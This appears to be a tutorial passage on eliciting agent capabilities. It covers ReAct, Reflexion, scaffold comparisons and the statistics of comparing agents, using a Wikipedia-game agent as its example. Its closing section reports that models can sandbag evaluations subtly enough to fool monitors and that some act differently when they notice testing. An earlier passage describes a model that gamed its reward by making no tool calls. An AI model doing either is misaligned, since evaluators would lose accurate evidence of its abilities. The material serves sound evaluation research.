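Gemini 3.1 won 29% of its hard games, which showed that it could find routes between distant pages. The losses are harder to interpret, because a different prompt, a better memory or a second try might have turned some of them into wins. This hardly matters in a game, but an evaluator who wants to claim that a model cannot break into a server has only failures as evidence, and the scaffold may have caused any of them. The evaluator therefore has to try hard to get the model to succeed before making that claim.

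### The logic of elicitation

METR (2024), a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced models, gives three reasons for this effort in its elicitation guidelines. Someone who steals a model, or downloads one that its developer has released, can train it further. Users of a popular model will try prompts and tools the evaluator never thought of. A developer might have adjusted a model so that it fails the test but keeps most of the underlying ability.

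Evaluators have six main levers, each of which a learner could apply to the Wikipedia agent.

| Lever | Example in the Wikipedia game |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Ask the model to explain each move before making it |
| Tools | Add a tool that tests a route |
| Memory | Carry notes from page to page |
| Information | Show the model a summary of the goal article |
| Attempts | Let the agent play each game several times |
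| Further training | Train the model on winning games |

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The institute's researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study and report both the techniques that worked and those that failed.

METR's guidelines ask the evaluator to do some basic elicitation, read the failed runs and sort them by cause. A "spurious" failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task, such as repairing a bug that cuts off the instructions. The evaluator should fix it and run the task again, or count the run as a success. A "real" failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, has no obvious fix and counts against the model if honest attempts to fix it don't work. A "tradeoff" failure has a fix that would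 help on some tasks and hurt on others.

In the Wikipedia game, a crash caused by rate limits is a spurious failure, while placing a Croatian village in Serbia looks like a real one. Clearing the history is a tradeoff, because it shortens the agent's input but removes its record of the pages it has visited. Loops are harder to classify, because METR lists repeated unhelpful actions as spurious but sticking with a poor strategy for too long as a tradeoff. The choice affects the score, since an evaluator who calls loops spurious may fix them and replay the games. METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses and had not tested whether the categories are valid.

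### ReAct

An agent normally chooses from the set of actions *A* that its environment allows. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, enlarged that set to

Â = *A* ∪ *L*

where *L* is the set of all possible pieces of text. They called an output from *L* a thought. A thought changes nothing in the environment and brings back no result, but it stays in the history, where the model can use it at the next step. The model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the result and writes another thought. On longer tasks, it decides for itself when a thought is needed. In 2022 models had to be shown how to do this, so the researchers put a few handwritten examples in each prompt.

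The researchers mainly used Google's PaLM-540B. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the model could search for an article, look up a phrase in it, or finish with an answer. To find out what the thoughts contributed, the researchers removed them from the examples and ran the tests again. They also tried reasoning without any actions on the two question sets.

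| Test | Actions only | Reasoning only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (answering questions) | 25.7% | 29.4% | 27.4% |
| Fever (checking claims) | 58.9% | 56.3% | 60.9% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) | 45% | not tested | 71% |
| WebShop (buying a product that fits a request) | 30.1% | not tested | 40.0% |

Thoughts helped a little with questions and much more with long tasks. On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than reasoning without access to Wikipedia. The researchers read a sample of the runs and found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the reasoning-only failures and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, often because the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions, much as the Wikipedia agents do.

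The ALFWorld figures come from the best of several prompts for each method. Across six ReAct prompts, which differed only in their worked examples, success ranged from 48% to 71%. An evaluator who tried only the worst prompt would have underestimated the model's success rate with ReAct by 23 points.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for these gains. It attributes performance on tasks such as ALFWorld to how closely the examples resemble the task, and finds that even swapping in synonyms can impair the method. Resemblance alone doesn't explain the 26-point gap in ALFWorld, because Yao and colleagues' actions-only prompts used the same examples with the thoughts removed. The thoughts may still have helped by giving hints about that kind of task, in which case part of the gain would come from the information in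 those hints.

In the invented game from "Canada" to "Monty Python", the agent is on "British Empire" and has just learned that the page has no link to the goal. A model that only acts might try "India" next. A model using ReAct might first write: "Monty Python was a British comedy group. This page is about history, so I need one about modern Britain. United Kingdom should lead to British culture." It would then move to "United Kingdom" and look for a page on culture. In *wikigame-agent*, the agent keeps this plan after the move only if the user has turned on notes.

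### Reflexion

ReAct works within one attempt. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, gave an agent a way to learn from one attempt to the next without retraining the model:

1. The agent attempts the task, using ReAct or another method.
2. A scoring step decides whether the attempt succeeded. It may use an answer key, a simple rule, software tests or another call to a model.
3. After a failure, a model reads the record of the attempt and writes a note on what went wrong and what to try next.
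4. The scaffold saves the note, resets the task and starts again with the note in the prompt. It usually keeps only the last one to three notes.

In ALFWorld, a ReAct agent with these notes completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. An attempt counted as failed if the agent took more than 30 actions or kept repeating an action and getting the same response. The comparison agent also retried after each failure but wrote no notes. It stopped improving after six or seven rounds and finished 22 points behind. Because both agents could retry, the gap measures the effect of the notes rather than the extra attempts.

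On 100 HotpotQA questions, Reflexion raised a GPT-4 ReAct agent's score from 39% to 51%. The scoring step used the correct answers, so the agent was always told when it was wrong. An agent answering a user's new question would not get this feedback.

The programming experiments show how much Reflexion depends on that signal. GPT-4 solved 60% of 50 hard Rust programming problems in a single attempt, and 68% when it wrote its own tests and reflected on the results. With reflection but no tests it solved only 52%, because it could not identify code that was already correct and made harmful edits. With tests but no reflection, it stayed at 60%. On a set of Python problems, Reflexion scored 77.1%, below the baseline of 80.1%, and about 16% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong.

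Reflexion also failed to help in WebShop. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the agent was neither improving nor writing useful notes. They concluded that the method works poorly on tasks that need a lot of varied exploration. A hard Wikipedia game may also need that kind of exploration.

The game does at least provide a clear signal of failure, since the program can check whether the agent reached the goal. Suppose the agent moves from "British Empire" to "India" and wanders among pages on former colonies until it runs out of moves. It might then write, "I stayed among former colonies, and none of those pages led to comedy. From British Empire, go to United Kingdom and look for culture." It starts again from "Canada" with this note in its prompt. A win would show that the agent can learn from a failed game, but not that it would do better in a different game, because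 the note contains part of the route.

According to *wikigame-agent*, the original notebook left the `check_path` tool unimplemented. The port's version gives feedback during a game, whereas Reflexion requires a finished attempt and a sign that it failed. The port's notes aren't Reflexion either, since they carry over only between moves in the same game.

### When the model already reasons

Many current models reason before they act without being told to, and the port now relies on this. Version 0.6.1 had three agents, one of which was ReAct. The single loop that replaced them works much like ReAct, using the model's own reasoning before each move.

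For models that don't reason by themselves, the `--proxy-reasoning` option splits each move into two calls. Tools are off in the first, so the model can only write text, and it makes its move in the second. Models that can reason may also need the right setting. According to the port's documentation, OpenAI's GPT-5 family defaults to minimal reasoning, with which "the agent will flounder". A learner who overlooks this could blame the model for a loss that changing the setting would have prevented.

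Both methods remain in use. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of how well agents organise scattered records, runs a ReAct agent alongside four public scaffolds, including OpenAI's Codex. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) combines Reflexion with a ReAct agent and keeps up to three notes.

Training can improve an agent in ways that prompting can't. *Qwen3-1.7B-Wiki* describes training a small model to play a version of the Wikipedia game that lists the links on each page and allows 15 turns. The untrained model won 13.5% of its games. It often wrote badly formed tool calls and spent too long second-guessing itself. The developer first trained it on about 200 successful games played by a larger model, DeepSeek V3, which raised its success rate to 41%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wins and correct tool use then raised the rate to 49.4%. For comparison, GPT-4.1 mini won 79.4%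 of its games.

The model probably didn't learn much from 200 games about how the world's subjects connect. Much of the first gain probably came from fixing its tool calls and habits, in which case the original 13.5% understated what it could do. With eight tries per game, both trained versions won at least once in more than 79.4% of games, which was GPT-4.1 mini's figure with a single try. An early version of the reward gave full marks for tool use if the model made no incorrect calls, and the model learned to make no calls at all.

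### How much scaffolds still add

In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software, by almost 40% over a simple ReAct agent, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The gap then appeared to narrow. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects SWE-bench results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the results range from 73.2% to 77.6%, though this range combines two models.

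METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two products with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds on long tasks. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 beat plain ReAct in 50.7% of samples, which is close to chance. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's more elaborate scaffold in only 14.5% of samples. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), three recent open models attempted 642 coding tasks in three scaffolds. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, while the task explained 32%. The scaffold had more effect on token use, with Kimi K3 using twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

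Other studies find large effects. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on assistant tasks that involve browsing and reading files. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 percentage points. That figure leaves out runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The ReAct agent also had different web tools from the other two, so the loop may not explain the whole gap. Starace also turned off the models' built-in reasoning, which probably left more room for a scaffold to improve results.

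Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard and found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did, after allowing for cost. Many of those scaffolds were specialised for one benchmark, whereas *SWE-Bench Pro V2* compared general coding tools. The same scaffold could help one model and hurt another, so the researchers advise anyone measuring maximum capability to run several scaffolds and take the best result.

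A scaffold seems likely to help most when it supplies something the model lacks. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports an experiment in which long-term memory raised a coding agent's score by 5.6 points and tools raised it by 3.3, while a new system prompt alone lowered it by 2.3. None of this work tested the Wikipedia game, but memory is a sensible place for a learner to start because the agents often return to pages they have already seen.

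### Comparing two agents

Suppose a learner's first agent wins 12 of 30 games and a new version wins 18 of another 30. The success rate has gone from 40% to 60%, but an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

(*p*₂ − *p*₁) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

With 30 games per agent, the interval for the difference in win rates runs from about −5 to +45 points, so the new agent might be much better or slightly worse. With 48 and 72 wins in 120 games each, the win rates are still 40% and 60%, but the interval narrows to between 8 and 32 points. Some ARENA participants had asked for guidance on baselines and statistical significance, and this calculation is a good start.

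Giving both agents the same pairs of start and goal articles can make the comparison more precise, because neither agent can draw an easier set. Suppose the new agent wins all 12 games that the old one won, plus six more. If the agents were equally good, all six games with differing results would go to the same agent only about 3% of the time. Now suppose the new agent wins 12 games that the old one lost, and loses six that the old one won. The totals are still 12 and 18, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 24% of the time.

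Playing 30 games four times each provides less evidence than playing 120 different games, because an agent tends to win every attempt at a game that is easy for it. Starace ran each question three times and grouped the attempts by question when calculating the uncertainty.

The agents also need the same number of tries and the same token budget. An agent that wins 40% of its games could win up to 87% of them at least once in four tries, since 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87. The true figure would be lower if some games are much harder than others. A Reflexion agent with four tries should therefore be compared with an agent that also gets four tries but writes no notes. METR gave each model the same token budget in both scaffolds, then quadrupled Claude Code's in case it needed more, which barely changed the result.

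Finally, the learner should test the chosen agent on games that weren't used to choose it. If eight versions each play 30 games with a true success rate of 50%, the best score will average about 63% by luck alone. METR's guidelines separate development tasks from final test tasks, and treat a much higher score on the development tasks as a possible sign of overfitting. A prompt that recommends going through "United Kingdom" might do well in the practice games and badly elsewhere. The learner should also delete any Reflexion notes before the final test, since they may contain routes.

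### What a low score leaves open

An agent that loses all 30 games may still be able to win. The highest true success rate that would produce such a run at least 5% of the time is the solution to

(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05

which is about 9.5%. At that rate, someone who could make ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. It would take about 300 straight losses to bring the limit down to 1%. These limits also apply only to the scaffold that the evaluator used.

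METR accepts that nobody can rule out another team finding a better elicitation strategy, because one of a hundred new strategies might produce a large gain within a week. It asks evaluators to declare only that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to beat their score.

A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI found that models could do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. It searched more than 2,700 transcripts from its own tests and found no model that wrote about intending to underperform, though a few noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently. Its report covers models released up to October 2025. The search could have missed a model that didn't write its intention down, and deliberate failures are also hard for monitors to tell from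 honest mistakes.

Comparing scaffolds may not expose sandbagging, because a model could deliberately underperform in all of them. METR suggests testing the evaluation itself on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to hide its abilities unless the prompt contains a password. If the evaluators can't bring out those abilities without the password, they might also miss sandbagging in a model that wasn't deliberately trained to do it. In its risk assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used test scores, but it also examined the model's reasoning and relied on information from OpenAI about the model's training and expected capabilities.
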